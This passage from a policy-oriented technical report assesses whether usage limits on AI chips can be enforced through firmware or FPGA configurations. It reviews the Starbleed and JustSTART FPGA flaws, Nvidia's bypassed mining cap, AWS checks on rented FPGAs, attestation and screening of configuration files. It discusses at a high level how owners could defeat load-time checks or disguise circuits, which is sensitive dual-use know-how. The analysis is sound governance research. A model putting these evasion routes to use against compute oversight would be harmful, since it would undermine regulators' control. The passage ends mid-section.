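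Firmware updates can also carry harmful changes. Nvidia signs the firmware for its GPUs, so the company, a government that compelled it or a thief with its signing key could in principle release a version that slows or stops the chips that install it. A GPU with no kill switch today could therefore gain one through an update. The owner's main protection is the ability to refuse that update.

Some usage limits would remove owners' freedom to refuse updates. The compulsory updates in the CNAS design, for example, would force owners to accept unwelcome changes along with repairs. This objection is stronger than the claim that every built-in control is a backdoor, because a compulsory update channel gives its operator more power than a location check or even a fixed operation cap does.

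An FPGA owner who holds the signing key has less to fear from the manufacturer, but a regulator would need that owner's cooperation to keep a usage limit in the circuit. That regulator would therefore have more reason than most to rely on meters, registries and site visits.

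## Have load-time checks held in buyers' hands?

Limits in firmware or in an FPGA's configuration work only if the chip refuses files that the right party hasn't approved. Nobody has tested this on an AI accelerator with a usage limit, so the evidence comes from other chips. University researchers have examined the protections on FPGAs for more than a decade, and in 2021 Nvidia put a usage limit on gaming cards that it sold to people who wanted the limit removed.

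Load-time checks have a poor record on both Xilinx and Nvidia chips. Researchers have defeated the checks on two successive generations of chips from Xilinx, the largest FPGA maker at the time. Nvidia accidentally lifted part of its limit on mining speed in less than three weeks, and miners had full speed on some cards after about fourteen months.

### A flaw that only new silicon could fix

FPGA makers began to offer encrypted configurations around 2000. The protection is supposed to keep outsiders from reading the configuration (confidentiality) and ensure that the chip loads only unaltered configurations from the right source (authenticity). Researchers defeated the encryption on some older Xilinx chips in 2011 and on some Altera chips in 2014, but they needed physical access and laboratory equipment.

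In April 2020, Ender, Moradi and Paar reported in *The Unpatchable Silicon* that attackers could completely defeat both guarantees on Xilinx's 7-Series chips, at low cost and without sophisticated tools. The older Virtex-6 family was also vulnerable. The researchers had told Xilinx about the flaw on 24 September 2019, and the company confirmed the next day that it could not patch it without changing the silicon. They nicknamed the flaw Starbleed, and Ruhr University Bochum's *Critical “Starbleed” vulnerability in FPGA chips identified* (2020) states that only replacing the chip removes the risk.

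Most customers could not realistically replace their chips. The 7-Series brought in about 35% of Xilinx's revenue in 2018, and Xilinx had about half the FPGA market, so the series accounted for roughly a sixth of all FPGA sales. Many of these chips are in equipment that stays in service for decades.

Xilinx didn't think the finding changed much. In an advisory quoted by The Hacker News (2020), it compared the attack's difficulty to that of known attacks, which it said "do not weaken their security posture". It also told Clarke, who reported the story in *‘Starbleed’ vulnerability revealed in Xilinx FPGAs*, that the only proven method required "close, physical access" to the system, and it advised customers to add tamper protection. The researchers thought a remote attack might be possible on some products. Electronic Design, a trade magazine, accepted their results but thought the general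 press had been too gloomy.

Xilinx's reply is reasonable for a customer trying to keep strangers away from a product, but it doesn't help a regulator, because the buyer of a restricted chip has close physical access from the day it arrives.

National Instruments' *Starbleed* explains that the company's products contain Xilinx FPGAs but don't use the affected feature, so its customers were not exposed to the flaw. The example also suggests that this optional protection may often be off.

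The newer UltraScale and UltraScale+ families were not affected, and their encryption appeared to be entirely new. Amir Moradi, one of the researchers, thought the same flaw was highly unlikely to recur in Xilinx's latest series. Ender and colleagues also praised the Zynq-7000, a chip that combines processors with programmable fabric, because its encryption engine can be patched.

### A flaw in the signature check

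The same flaw didn't recur in UltraScale and UltraScale+, but these chips have a different one. Ender, Hahn and colleagues (2024) found in *JustSTART* that the chips' signature check could fail, letting a chip load a configuration that the holder of the signing key had never approved. Like the earlier flaw, this one is in fixed logic and can't be patched.

AMD, which by then owned Xilinx, learned of the flaw in February 2023 and published *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) almost a year later. According to the advisory, the flaw affects devices that check signatures without also requiring encryption. This time a setting helps, because the customer can program a one-time fuse that makes the chip accept only encrypted configurations. AMD adds that a customer who doesn't need to keep the configuration secret needn't take special care of the encryption key, and it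 offers a fuller response paper under a non-disclosure agreement.

Before 2024, a careful designer might have left encryption off. Ender and colleagues note that a US Department of Defense guide recommended authentication alone as the defence against swapped configurations, and that Xilinx's documents did not clearly recommend using both protections. Designers of open-source circuits also had less reason to encrypt, because they had no secret to protect. The same would be true of the guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne propose, because its circuit would be published.

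The fuse is a good remedy for an owner who wants the check to work, but to protect a usage limit it would have to be in place before the sale. Suppose a manufacturer had programmed its own signing key into an FPGA accelerator card, as in the arrangement described earlier, but had not required encryption. Once the flaw became public, the manufacturer could protect new cards, but it would need buyers' cooperation to protect those already sold, and a buyer who disliked the limit would have no reason to help. The concern extends beyond small embedded devices. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-20570* (2024), an entry in a Spanish government vulnerability database, lists several of AMD's Alveo data-centre cards among the affected products.

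Nobody is known to have used the flaw outside a laboratory at the time. The flaw's official record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2023-20570*, includes an assessment from the day after publication in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA found no exploitation.

### Advisories since then

AMD has continued to publish advisories about its programmable chips. These four give a fair idea of the range:

| Published | Products | What failed | Response |
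|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Some large UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips | Authenticity and, in some cases, confidentiality | An advisory; the fault was in AMD's design software, which accepted insecure settings |
| September 2025 | Artix and Kintex chips in the 7-Series | Confidentiality of data in the running circuit | Customers can add a protective circuit to their designs |
| November 2025 | Zynq UltraScale+ | A barrier between secure and ordinary software | A firmware release on 20 November |
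| September 2026 | 7-Series and, in principle, Zynq-7000 | Confidentiality of some partial configurations | Physical security and protective enclosures |

The June 2024 case, described in AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale 3D ICs and UltraScale+ 3D ICs* (2024), shows that a check can fail because of a mistake made away from the chip. A configuration produced with the insecure settings could help an outsider forge others with the same key that the device would accept as authentic.

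The September 2025 finding is relevant to tamper-responsive designs. FPGAs have sensors meant to trigger the erasure of secrets when someone tampers with the chip, and Ruhr University Bochum's *Researchers Uncover New Security Vulnerability in FPGA Chips* (2025) reports that the sensors often failed to react in time. The researchers built and tested a countermeasure. AMD believes it can work but has not confirmed this, and in December 2025 its bulletin still listed twelve other product groups, including Versal and the Alveo cards, as under investigation.

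In the September 2026 bulletin, AMD advises customers to "treat physical possession of the device as out-of-scope" for the 7-Series' confidentiality guarantees. The attack requires specialised laboratory equipment, but AMD is stating that it never designed this protection to withstand a determined person who has the chip.

Puschner, Becker and colleagues write in *Patching FPGAs* (2024) that effective protection exists in theory but that implementations often have flaws. They recommend using FPGAs as trust anchors only where an attacker can't manipulate the configuration. In 2019, other researchers defeated an FPGA-based trust anchor in Cisco routers. That FPGA had much the same role as the FPGA enforcers in flexHEG, where a small programmable device is used to establish that a larger machine can be trusted.

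These results do not necessarily apply to every FPGA. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), a survey, concludes that each platform needs its own assessment. Much of the public evidence comes from a small community of researchers in and around Bochum, and *JustSTART* covers only Xilinx chips, although the researchers planned to extend their work to other vendors. Altera's recent chips may have a better record because they are more secure, or because fewer people have published on them.

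AMD promises more security in its newest products. According to NCNOnline, its second-generation Kintex UltraScale+ chips, announced in February 2026, have authenticated operation, secure key management and cryptography that meets CNSA 2.0, the US National Security Agency's standard for resisting quantum computers. These are AMD's descriptions, not the results of outside tests. AMD plans to keep the family available until at least 2045, so if someone finds a flaw in its fixed logic, affected chips could be in use for a very long time.

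### Nvidia's cap on cryptocurrency mining

The closest thing to a field test of a usage limit on GPUs began in February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to go to gamers. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced that the new RTX 3060 would detect the mining of Ethereum, then the main currency mined on GPUs, and run it at about half speed. Nvidia later called the cap Lite Hash Rate, after the rate at which a card performs the repetitive calculations of mining.

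Nvidia was confident. It first said that nobody could hack the software to remove the limiter, then gave a longer explanation to PC Gamer, which published it in *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*. "End users cannot remove the hash limiter from the driver", the company said, because the driver, the chip and the firmware on the card all had to agree through a secure exchange. (The driver is the software through which a computer's operating system controls the card.)

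Nvidia's RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February. By the middle of March, Nvidia itself had released a driver for developers that lacked part of the card's mining limiter. The company withdrew the driver, saying it "inadvertently included code used for internal development". Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that withdrawing it didn't help much. The cards accepted the driver because it had a genuine Nvidia signature, it had no expiry date, and so many people had copies that Nvidia couldn't stop them from sharing it. The damage was limited because the driver was for Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux, and because some of the other checks still worked.

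No signature check failed here. Petrie later worried about this kind of release, which is flawed but validly signed. An expiry date would have limited the effect of the mistake. For example, Aarne and Petrie's rule that each version lapses after about three months would have made the driver useless by the summer.

Nvidia restored the cap on the RTX 3060 with a later driver, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. In May 2021 it also extended the cap to three more models. Wuebbling, in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, said the extension covered only newly manufactured cards, which would carry a label. Nvidia could perhaps have tried to use a driver update to cap cards people had already bought, but owners who had paid for full speed would have had good reason to refuse it.

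Outsiders then wore the cap down:

- In August 2021, mining software reached about 70% of full speed on capped cards, according to TechPowerUp. That recovered two-fifths of what the cap had taken away.
- On 7 May 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced software that restored full speed on some cards, as The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported. An outside test on an RTX 3080 Ti measured 117 million calculations per second, up from 85 to 88 million. Results on other cards were mixed, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* mentions RTX 3060 owners who saw no improvement.
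- Soon afterwards, NiceHash reached 90% on the cards with Nvidia's revised version of the cap, which had come out that year (Tom's Hardware reported the figure).

In October 2022, Nvidia's drivers stopped applying the cap. Ethereum had ended mining on 15 September, so there was little left to limit. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reports that the cap had already become mostly, if not entirely, circumventable.

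The cap may still have helped make the cards less attractive to miners, as Nvidia intended. Ethereum mining lasted almost nineteen months after the RTX 3060 went on sale, and for the first fourteen, most owners of capped cards could not get full speed simply by installing software. But fourteen months is less than half the shortest time that Petrie and Aarne expect older AI chips to stay relevant at the frontier after a new generation appears, so a limit on AI accelerators would have to last longer.

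### Reading a secret and loading a forgery

For a usage limit, a failure of authenticity is usually much worse than a failure of confidentiality. If outsiders can read the configuration that contains a licence check, they learn how the check works, which does little harm if the design was going to be public anyway. If they can load their own configuration, they may be able to leave the check out.

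Conventional severity ratings don't reflect this. The 2024 flaw in signature checking scored only 3.3 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs local access to the device. The Zynq firmware flaw that AMD repaired in 2025 scored 8.6, though on a newer version of the scale, according to AMD's *Missing Use of the Secure Flag in Zynq™ UltraScale+™ SoC Trusted Firmware* (2025). These ratings make sense for most customers, but a regulator would probably reverse the order, because the low-rated flaw affects the step that keeps the limit in place, and the person with local access is the one the limit is meant to restrain.

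Confidentiality still matters where a limit depends on a secret held on the chip. Petrie's main design avoids this dependence by putting only a public key on the chip, but remote attestation requires a private key, and anyone who extracted it could sign false reports in the chip's name. Losing confidentiality can also mean losing authenticity, as Ender and colleagues found on the 7-Series.

### Repairing a check

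AMD fixed the Zynq firmware flaw with a new release. It can't fix the 2020 and 2024 flaws in chips already sold, because the circuits that check a configuration are not themselves reprogrammable.

Baker and colleagues expect similar unrepairable flaws in AI chips' own verification features unless manufacturers make a major effort, especially if the mechanism is complex or its rules change. This is a reason to keep the fixed part small and to check it thoroughly before manufacture. Ender and colleagues thought the 2020 flaw was already visible in Xilinx's published documentation, and that a formal model, a mathematical description that a computer can test exhaustively, could have exposed it. El-Hadedy's proofs about the WADJET gate are this kind of check, applied to a much smaller circuit.

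They also recommended making the encryption engine patchable. Newer families have moved in that direction, since a replaceable program, the PLM, loads most of the files on a Versal chip. The PLM has had flaws too. AMD's *Versal™ Adaptive SoC* describes one, which AMD rated as medium severity, that could let one part of the system overwrite memory that should be protected. Such flaws can be fixed, but only on devices whose owners install the fix. An owner subject to a usage limit may prefer the flawed version, so the chip would also need rollback protection.

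### One card and thousands of chips

A miner with a single RTX 3060 had a modest incentive to remove the cap. Smith estimated that an uncapped card could earn about $5 a day in March 2021. If the cap halved that, removing it was worth about $2.50 a day, which would have covered the card's $329 list price in four and a half months if mining had stayed as profitable.

The stakes for AI chips are several orders of magnitude higher. A smuggler with 2,400 accelerators worth $30,000 each would hold $72 million of hardware. A throttle that cut unlicensed chips to 1% of their speed would destroy nearly all of that value, so it would make sense to spend a few million dollars removing it. If the chips served a military or strategic purpose, the budget could be much larger. O'Gara and colleagues therefore argue that protections against tampering may need to be unusually reliable.

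The difference in scale partly favours the defender. An operator with thousands of chips has to keep them all working for years, wants the manufacturer's support and new firmware, and would be a conspicuous target for investigators. By contrast, someone with a gaming card can try an unofficial program and go back to the old one if it fails. Some FPGA weaknesses have also required laboratory work on the physical chip. If each chip has its own secret and opening one reveals nothing about the others, an attacker would have to repeat that slow work on thousands of chips.

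In the mining case, though, NiceHash developed the workaround once and distributed it to customers who wanted to mine, so many owners of one or two cards benefited from the work of a well-motivated engineering team. The same could happen with AI chips if a successful workaround were just a file. This fits Petrie's rule of thumb to worry most about attacks that cost almost nothing to repeat.

In 2022, hackers who had broken into Nvidia threatened to publish its driver code and a way around the mining cap, TechPowerUp reported. A regulator relying on a vendor's firmware would have to consider break-ins at the vendor as well as tampering by the buyer.

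### Why AI accelerators have no record

There is no comparable history for governance limits on AI accelerators, because nobody has deployed one. The H100's signed firmware and attestation are widely used, but few owners have had a reason to attack them as they would a licence check. Few public failures would therefore be weak evidence of how well the H100's checks would hold if thousands of owners wanted them to fail.

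The hardware may also need changes first. Baker and colleagues note that Nvidia's GPUs lack a hardware security module, a separate component that only guards keys and performs security checks, and instead rely on a processor with broader duties. Petrie and colleagues concede that early versions of flexHEG may have to compromise on security, so the first governance limits could be weaker than the designs in the literature.

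Independent testing of data-centre accelerators is harder too. *JustSTART* used only chips on sale to anyone and incomplete public documentation, but its tests ran on hardware that was inexpensive compared with a $30,000 data-centre accelerator. Manufacturers find many problems without outside help. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's report that the 21 hardware vulnerabilities it discovered in 2024 were "all found internally". But a regulator can't count on learning about such findings quickly, or at all.

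People who defeat a governance limit would have less reason to announce it than NiceHash, which wanted customers. A developer or government secretly evading a limit would want the regulator to keep believing that the limit worked. The public prize that CNAS proposed for finding flaws in current AI chips would produce some evidence earlier, because it would reward people for reporting what they find.

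## Can anyone tell what a loaded configuration does?

Even if a chip's signature check works perfectly, someone still has to determine whether the approved file respects the usage limit. This is especially difficult on FPGAs because customers constantly produce new circuits and can swap parts of a circuit while the chip is running.

### Swapping part of a circuit

With partial reconfiguration, an FPGA's static region changes only when someone loads a full configuration file, as the survey *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA* (2022) explains. Designers normally use the static region for what every version of a product needs, such as the connections to memory and to the host computer. A manufacturer of accelerator cards could put a meter and a licence check there too, and leave the customer a replaceable region for the AI circuit.

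Suppose such a card powers on at 09:00, checks its full configuration and records the file's hash. At 11:00 the customer loads a partial file containing a different AI circuit. An inspector who reads the power-on record at 15:00 can accurately tell what was loaded at 09:00, but the part of the chip that does nearly all the computing has changed since then. The meter is still counting because it is in the static region. If it had been in the replaceable region, the 11:00 load could have removed it without changing the record.

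Approving each partial file separately doesn't fully solve this, because the chip can load the files in many combinations. AMD-Xilinx's example, with two regions and four modules for each, has sixteen. A design with ten regions and four modules for each would have 40 partial files and about a million combinations. This matters for any rule about the chip as a whole. If a rule allowed 1,500 multipliers per chip, two modules with 1,000 each would pass individual approval but break the rule if loaded together.

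Design software keeps the regions apart while engineers build the files. According to AMD's *Abstract Shell for Dynamic Function eXchange* (2025), the software completes the static region first, locks it, and then fits every later module around it. AMD-Xilinx says nobody can reprogram the static region of a finished design while the other regions change, which is true of partial loads. A full load replaces the static region too, so a meter there also needs a signature check on full files, with a key the customer doesn't hold.

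### Who approves each partial file

Intel's *Quartus® Prime Pro Edition User Guide* (2025), a manual for the software that builds circuits for Altera's chips, lists three optional safeguards for partial files on the Stratix 10 and Agilex 7 families. The owner can make the chip require a signature on each partial file, and can encrypt the files. A validation step can also confirm that a partial file uses only the parts of the chip that its author is allowed to use.

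Intel designed the validation step for chips shared by clients who don't trust each other. Intel's *Quartus® Prime Pro Edition User Guide* (2024) describes a platform owner who rents out parts of one FPGA. The clients trust the owner, but the owner may not trust any of them. The owner prepares a "mask" file that marks what each client may change. Intel's *Using PR Bitstream Security Verification* explains that the software needs both the client's file and the mask to generate the partial file that the chip will load, so the client's circuit can change only its own bits.

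A meter in the static region needs this kind of protection from the circuit next to it. But the software applies the mask while generating the file, so the protection depends on who runs the software. A cloud provider can run it for its clients. If the card is on the customer's premises, a regulator would want either the manufacturer to generate the files or the chip to enforce the boundary.

Coverage is still incomplete. In October 2024 the validation step worked only on Stratix 10, and by May 2025 Intel's guide included Agilex 7. Under the 2025 guide, all three safeguards exclude designs that nest one replaceable region inside another or allow part of the static region to be updated.

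Altera's chips can also recognise two different signers. Intel's *Partial Reconfiguration Multi-Authority Support* describes an arrangement for Agilex 7 in which the device owner signs the static region and a separate party signs partial files. The second party's key works only after the device owner has signed a certificate that admits it. Either party may sign a partial file, but only the device owner may sign the static region. Once the owner has switched authentication on, the chip requires a signature on every partial file, including nested ones. (This seems to conflict with the exclusion in the 2025 guide, and Intel's pages don't resolve the difference.)

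This would suit a usage limit rather well. The card's manufacturer could act as the device owner and sign a static region containing the meter, while the customer acted as the second signer and changed the AI circuit as often as it liked. The customer wouldn't have to submit its designs to anyone, which was the main disadvantage of having the vendor sign everything. One drawback is that encryption didn't yet work with two signers when Intel published its page, so the customer's designs would have had less protection. Another is that if the customer generates and signs its own partial files, nobody else is left to apply the mask.

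Academic proposals for sharing an FPGA focus on where each file comes from. Carelli, Basile and colleagues (2019), in *Securing Soft IP Cores in FPGA based Reconfigurable Mobile Heterogeneous Systems*, imagined phones with a small FPGA inside, for which app developers would supply circuits with their apps. Their threat model is unusually close to the one for usage limits, because one adversary is the phone's owner, who controls all its software and memory and may want to reload an older file to avoid an update. Their protocols are meant to ensure that each circuit comes from its developer unaltered, that nobody else can read it, and that only paying customers can load it. The protocols assume that the FPGA and its security circuits resist physical attack, which is doubtful given the record of load-time checks. They also don't consider what a circuit is for, and they accept any circuit that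 is the developer's own.

*Secure Aggregate Encryption with Identity-Based Authentication for Multi-Vendor FPGA Cloud Deployment* (2026) notes that work on securing configuration files has traditionally dealt with their confidentiality and integrity.

The last of the published safeguards is control of the configuration port, the internal connection through which a running circuit can load a new file. Whoever controls the port decides whether the new file loads. Amazon gives its customers' circuits no access to the port.

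### How Amazon checks circuits on rented FPGAs

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began renting out FPGAs in 2017 on servers called F1. It added a successor, F2, in late 2024 and retired F1 on 20 December 2025. An F2 server has up to eight large AMD FPGAs. The customer chooses the circuit but AWS keeps the chip, so this is about the best case for anyone who wants to check what an FPGA is doing.

AWS divides each FPGA into two parts. The "shell" is Amazon's own circuit, which handles the connection to the host computer and other housekeeping. The "custom logic" is the customer's circuit, and AWS leaves it 88% of the FPGA's resources. A new circuit gets onto the chip as follows:

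1. The customer designs a circuit and compiles it into a design checkpoint, a file that describes the finished layout but that an FPGA can't load.
2. The customer uploads the checkpoint, and AWS runs automated checks on it.
3. AWS generates the final configuration, then encrypts and signs it. AWS's *Amazon FPGA Images (AFIs) Guide* warns that this can take hours for a large design.
4. The customer receives an identifier, and uses it to ask for the configuration to be loaded next to the shell.

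A reply on AWS's forum from the F1 period, *aws afi generated by f1 instance*, says that Amazon gives nobody access to the final configuration files it generates, not even the customers who designed them.

AWS publishes the list of errors that can stop a build, which shows what the checks cover:

| What AWS checks | What a failure means |
|---|---|
| The hash of the submitted file | The file is damaged or isn't the one the customer described |
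| The shell version and device identifiers | The design doesn't fit Amazon's platform |
| Clock settings | AWS doesn't support the clocks in the design |
| Use of restricted blocks | The design includes parts of the chip that AWS reserves, such as the configuration ports and the chip's fuses |
| Loops in the logic | The design contains a path that feeds back into itself without a flip-flop to hold the value |

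AWS says it restricts certain blocks to keep the platform stable, and cites an advisory from AMD. None of the listed errors concerns what the circuit is for, so a design for training AI models passes or fails on the same grounds as one for analysing genomes.

The loop check can recognise a loop by its shape, without any information about why the designer put it there. In *Combinatorial Loop*, a question on AWS's forum, a customer called DjordjeM described a circuit in which a stored value determined how some lookup tables were connected. The value would never connect them in an actual loop, but the software flagged a possible one. One reply explained that the design software "has no knowledge of the design" and scans for such paths. It added that a random bit error could close the loop by accident, so AWS would not make an exception, which is a sensible rule for protecting hardware.

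AWS also watches the circuit while it runs. If the circuit draws more power than the server can reliably supply, the system cuts off its clocks, according to AWS's *Amazon FPGA Image (AFI) Management Tools*. If the circuit uses an address in the FPGA's high-bandwidth memory that AMD's manual doesn't define, the shell resets that section of the memory and blocks it until the customer reloads the configuration, according to AWS's specification. So AWS already enforces limits on FPGAs whose circuits it didn't design, but those limits cover electrical and memory behaviour.

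A cloud provider can do most of what a regulator would need. It generates and signs every file, controls the configuration port, can tell which image each FPGA holds, and can stop a circuit that misbehaves. Withdrawing approval is slower because, according to AWS, deleting an image or removing a user's permission to load it doesn't affect FPGAs that are already running it. To stop a forbidden circuit at once, the provider would have to clear the FPGA or shut down the server.

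On an FPGA that the customer owns, nobody is in Amazon's position unless the manufacturer has kept the signing key.

### What a hash can prove

Without a provider in the middle, an outsider must rely on remote attestation, the chip's own report of what it has loaded. Altera's Agilex 7 chips support this through a standard protocol called SPDM, according to Intel's *Overview of the Agilex™ 7 FPGAs and SoCs*.

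*Post-Quantum and Blockchain-Based Attestation for Trusted FPGAs in B5G Networks* (2025) describes a protocol of this kind for FPGAs in mobile networks. A server sends the FPGA a random number it has never used before. The FPGA replies with a report containing that number and a checksum of the encrypted configuration file, encrypted with a key the provider installed earlier. The server decrypts the report and, if everything matches, sends the key that unlocks the configuration. It records the result on a blockchain whether the check succeeds or fails.

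The random number prevents reuse, as in Petrie's licences. Sending the key last is useful for enforcement, because a device that fails the check can't use the file. A regulator could run the server and treat the key as a licence.

But the checksum is a hash, which identifies a file without describing it. A regulator who receives a hash can look it up on a list of files that someone has already examined. If the hash isn't on the list, the regulator learns only that the file is unfamiliar.

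A list of approved files would be short for GPU firmware. For FPGAs it could grow without end, because the same design produces a different file whenever the software arranges it differently on the chip. Stahle-Smith, Antley and colleagues (2026) used this effect to create test data in *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration*. By varying the software's layout settings, they turned 23 benchmark designs into 1,383 files. An approved list would need about 60 entries for each design, although a design's files do the same work apart from any malicious additions.

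The list is most practical for a finished accelerator card with a few official configurations, and presumably for military equipment too. The US Department of Defense guide relies on authentication, which makes sense for an organisation that has already reviewed the circuit it wants to protect. A regulator of AI chips, however, would face circuits that other people designed and that it had never seen.

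Attaching a check's result to a hash makes the hash more informative. Cloud customers currently have to let the provider inspect their designs, and can't confirm that the inspection is confidential. Bobda and coauthors propose a protocol in which the customer runs the checks instead. It combines the hash of the finished file with the hash of the check's results, so that a customer can't submit one file with the results for another. The provider then knows that this file passed this check. That would be very useful for a usage limit if there were a check that could recognise a violation.

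Attestation also has to keep up with partial loads. A chip could do this with a running record, as the security modules in ordinary computers do. Each time a file loads, the chip calculates

new record = hash(old record, hash of the file)

and discards the old record. If a chip loads file A and then file B, the final record depends on both files and on their order. An inspector with a list of the loads can repeat the calculation, and a list that leaves out a load gives the wrong answer. The record has to be in a part of the chip that the customer's files can't alter, and it tells the inspector which files ran but not what they did.

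### Screening for known bad circuits

Cloud providers have a reason to examine configurations, because one customer's circuit might damage the chip or interfere with another customer's circuit. Some researchers have tried to detect such circuits automatically. In *Detection and Classification of Malicious Bitstreams for FPGAs in Cloud Computing*, Chaudhuri and Chakrabarty (2023) trained a neural network to recognise configuration files containing ring oscillators, simple circuits that switch on and off very rapidly and can disturb the chip's power supply. In *Meta-Scanner*, Nassar, Krautter and colleagues look for circuits that cause excessive voltage drops, using information about the design instead of the design itself.

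Other work looks for hardware trojans. One approach is to reconstruct the circuit from the configuration file and then analyse it, but this is slow and often works for only one manufacturer's chips. *Real-time ML-based Defense Against Malicious Payload in Reconfigurable Embedded Systems* (Stahle-Smith, 2025), from a group at the University of South Carolina, instead applies machine learning to the file's raw bytes. The study used 122 files based on two kinds of circuit, one for AES encryption and one for RS232, an old standard for serial connections. The best classifier caught 97.14% of the malicious files and raised false alarms on 0.8% of the others.

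The group's 2026 study used 1,383 files and covered a wider range of designs, including encryption, communications, processors and display controllers. Its classifier scored 0.91 on the F1 measure, which combines misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The 2025 study's classifier scored 0.97. A lower score is what one would expect if variety makes the task harder, but the gap doesn't prove this because the classifiers differ.

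In the 2026 test, the classifier caught 127 malicious files and missed 7. Stahle-Smith and colleagues don't report the number of false alarms, but the overall score implies about 18 among roughly 143 harmless files, or one in eight. If a provider screened 10,000 files at those rates and 100 of them were malicious, it would catch about 95 and flag about 1,250 harmless ones. For each harmless file flagged, the provider would have to examine it by hand or turn away a legitimate customer.

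The result also calls for caution because the researchers don't report a test on designs that were absent from the training data. They kept a fifth of the files for testing, but with about 60 versions of each design, the classifier may have done well partly because it had seen other versions of the same design. The researchers also leave to future work how well the method resists deliberately disguised files.

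Screening speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. On a small development board, screening one file took 16.4 seconds, nearly all of it spent calculating statistics about the file. The researchers estimate that a dedicated circuit could do that part in about 46 milliseconds. Even 16.4 seconds would hardly matter to a cloud provider, since AWS can take hours to build a configuration.

The most relevant finding for usage limits may be that a second classifier identified which family a design belonged to, such as encryption or communications, with nearly perfect accuracy. So the bytes of a configuration file contain information about the kind of circuit, at least for designs like those in the training data. A similar classifier might learn to recognise common AI accelerators, but neither study tried this. The board they used also has only 53,200 lookup tables, whereas large data-centre FPGAs have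 more than a million.

### Why AI training has no pattern to match

Screening works best when the harm lies in the circuit's structure. A ring oscillator is a problem wherever it appears, so a screener can look for its structure, much as antivirus software looks for fragments of known viruses. AI training above a limit isn't defined by a particular circuit structure, so screening is less suited to detecting it.

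Training a neural network and running a trained one both consist largely of multiplying matrices. Physical simulations and signal processing also use matrix multiplication. A circuit that multiplies two 128-by-128 matrices is the same in all these cases. The uses differ in the numbers the host computer sends to the circuit and in what the host does with the results, and the configuration file contains neither.

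Some circuits reveal even less. An FPGA can be configured as a general-purpose processor, as in Huang's Precursor, and many AI designs for FPGAs are partly programmable so that they can run more than one model. An examiner who understood every gate of such a circuit would know which instructions it accepts, but not which program the owner will run on it later. GPUs present the same problem, because nobody can infer a GPU's use from its wiring, even when the wiring is undisputed.

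A usage limit is also hard to check from a configuration file because it applies to the total computation in a run. Suppose a rule prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations, and an FPGA performs 10¹³ operations a second. One chip would need more than 30,000 years to reach the limit, while 100,000 chips would need about 116 days. All 100,000 could hold identical files, and those files would be the same whether the run stopped after 100 days, within the limit, or after 130 days, over it. Examining a file could not show whether the run broke the rule, because the file contains neither the number of chips nor the length of the run.

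Mathematical proof doesn't solve this problem. El-Hadedy's proofs about the WADJET gate were possible because each property was precisely defined. To prove that a circuit can't be used to train an AI model, someone would first have to define training just as precisely. A definition broad enough to cover every training method would probably also cover much ordinary arithmetic.

An engineer who accidentally includes a loop in a design wants to know about it, but a developer evading a usage limit would design the circuit to get past the screener. The developer would probably know roughly how the screener worked if thousands of customers had to pass it. The published detection rates come from standard benchmark circuits whose designers weren't trying to beat these classifiers, so a regulator's detection rates would probably be lower.

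### Limiting a circuit without understanding it

Working out how much a circuit could compute is much easier than working out what it is for. Whoever generates the configuration file can count the design's multiplier blocks and check its clock speed. A design with 1,000 multiplier blocks running at 500 million ticks a second can perform at most 5 × 10¹¹ multiplications a second in those blocks, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ in a 30-day month. A careful count would also include any multipliers made from ordinary logic cells. AWS already checks the clocks and the use of certain blocks, so a cap on multipliers would be a small addition to its checks.

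The cap would apply regardless of purpose, so it would limit a hospital's image processing as much as a laboratory's AI model. It also wouldn't stop someone from using many chips. Ten thousand FPGAs at this cap could together perform 1.3 × 10²² multiplications a month, so a regulator would also need to limit the connections between chips, or at least know who was renting large numbers of them.

A meter in the static region could measure usage as it happens. AWS already requires customers' circuits to connect to parts of its shell. According to AWS, the controller for the FPGA's ordinary memory doesn't work unless the customer's design connects it to a statistics interface in the shell. A design that uses the high-bandwidth memory without connecting AWS's monitor fails to build. A provider could use the same method to require a meter for memory traffic, one of the quantities on RAND's list,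 and stop the circuit when its allowance ran out.

The meter would measure how much data had moved, but not what the data meant. AWS promotes F2 for analysing genomes and graph databases, which also involve heavy memory traffic. A workable rule might therefore give every customer a generous allowance and require those who wanted more to explain why or accept an inspection. Petrie's licences similarly apply regardless of purpose.

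On a card that the customer owns, the meter would be only as secure as the signature check and the boundary around the static region. The customer would also lose some of the chip's resources. Amazon's shell, which does much more than metering, takes up 12% of the FPGA's resources.

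## What is certified and what is running

Export officials have to rate a chip before it is sold, when an FPGA has no circuit to rate. The United States rates an FPGA by the most it could ever compute, whatever circuit the buyer loads. Regulators of radio equipment and cryptographic hardware have already faced a similar problem, because they certified equipment together with its software and some owners then changed the software. Regulators of AI chips would face the same problem if a usage limit were set in firmware or a configuration file.

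### Rating a chip that has no circuit yet

The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, rated a chip by its operations per second, the bits in each operation, and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. One commenter objected that programmable chips have "no inherent communications or calculations capability", and asked for either a practical manual or permission to use the measures that other export rules already applied to programmable chips.

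The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, replied in October 2023. It had considered writing a guide with its technical advisers, but decided instead to rewrite the control and simplify the calculation. Another commenter had complained that the 2022 rule never defined an "operation", and the bureau agreed that the measure was ambiguous. Its two-sentence reply about programmable chips didn't explain how to find the performance of a chip that hasn't yet been programmed with a circuit.

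The rewritten control, numbered 3A090, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

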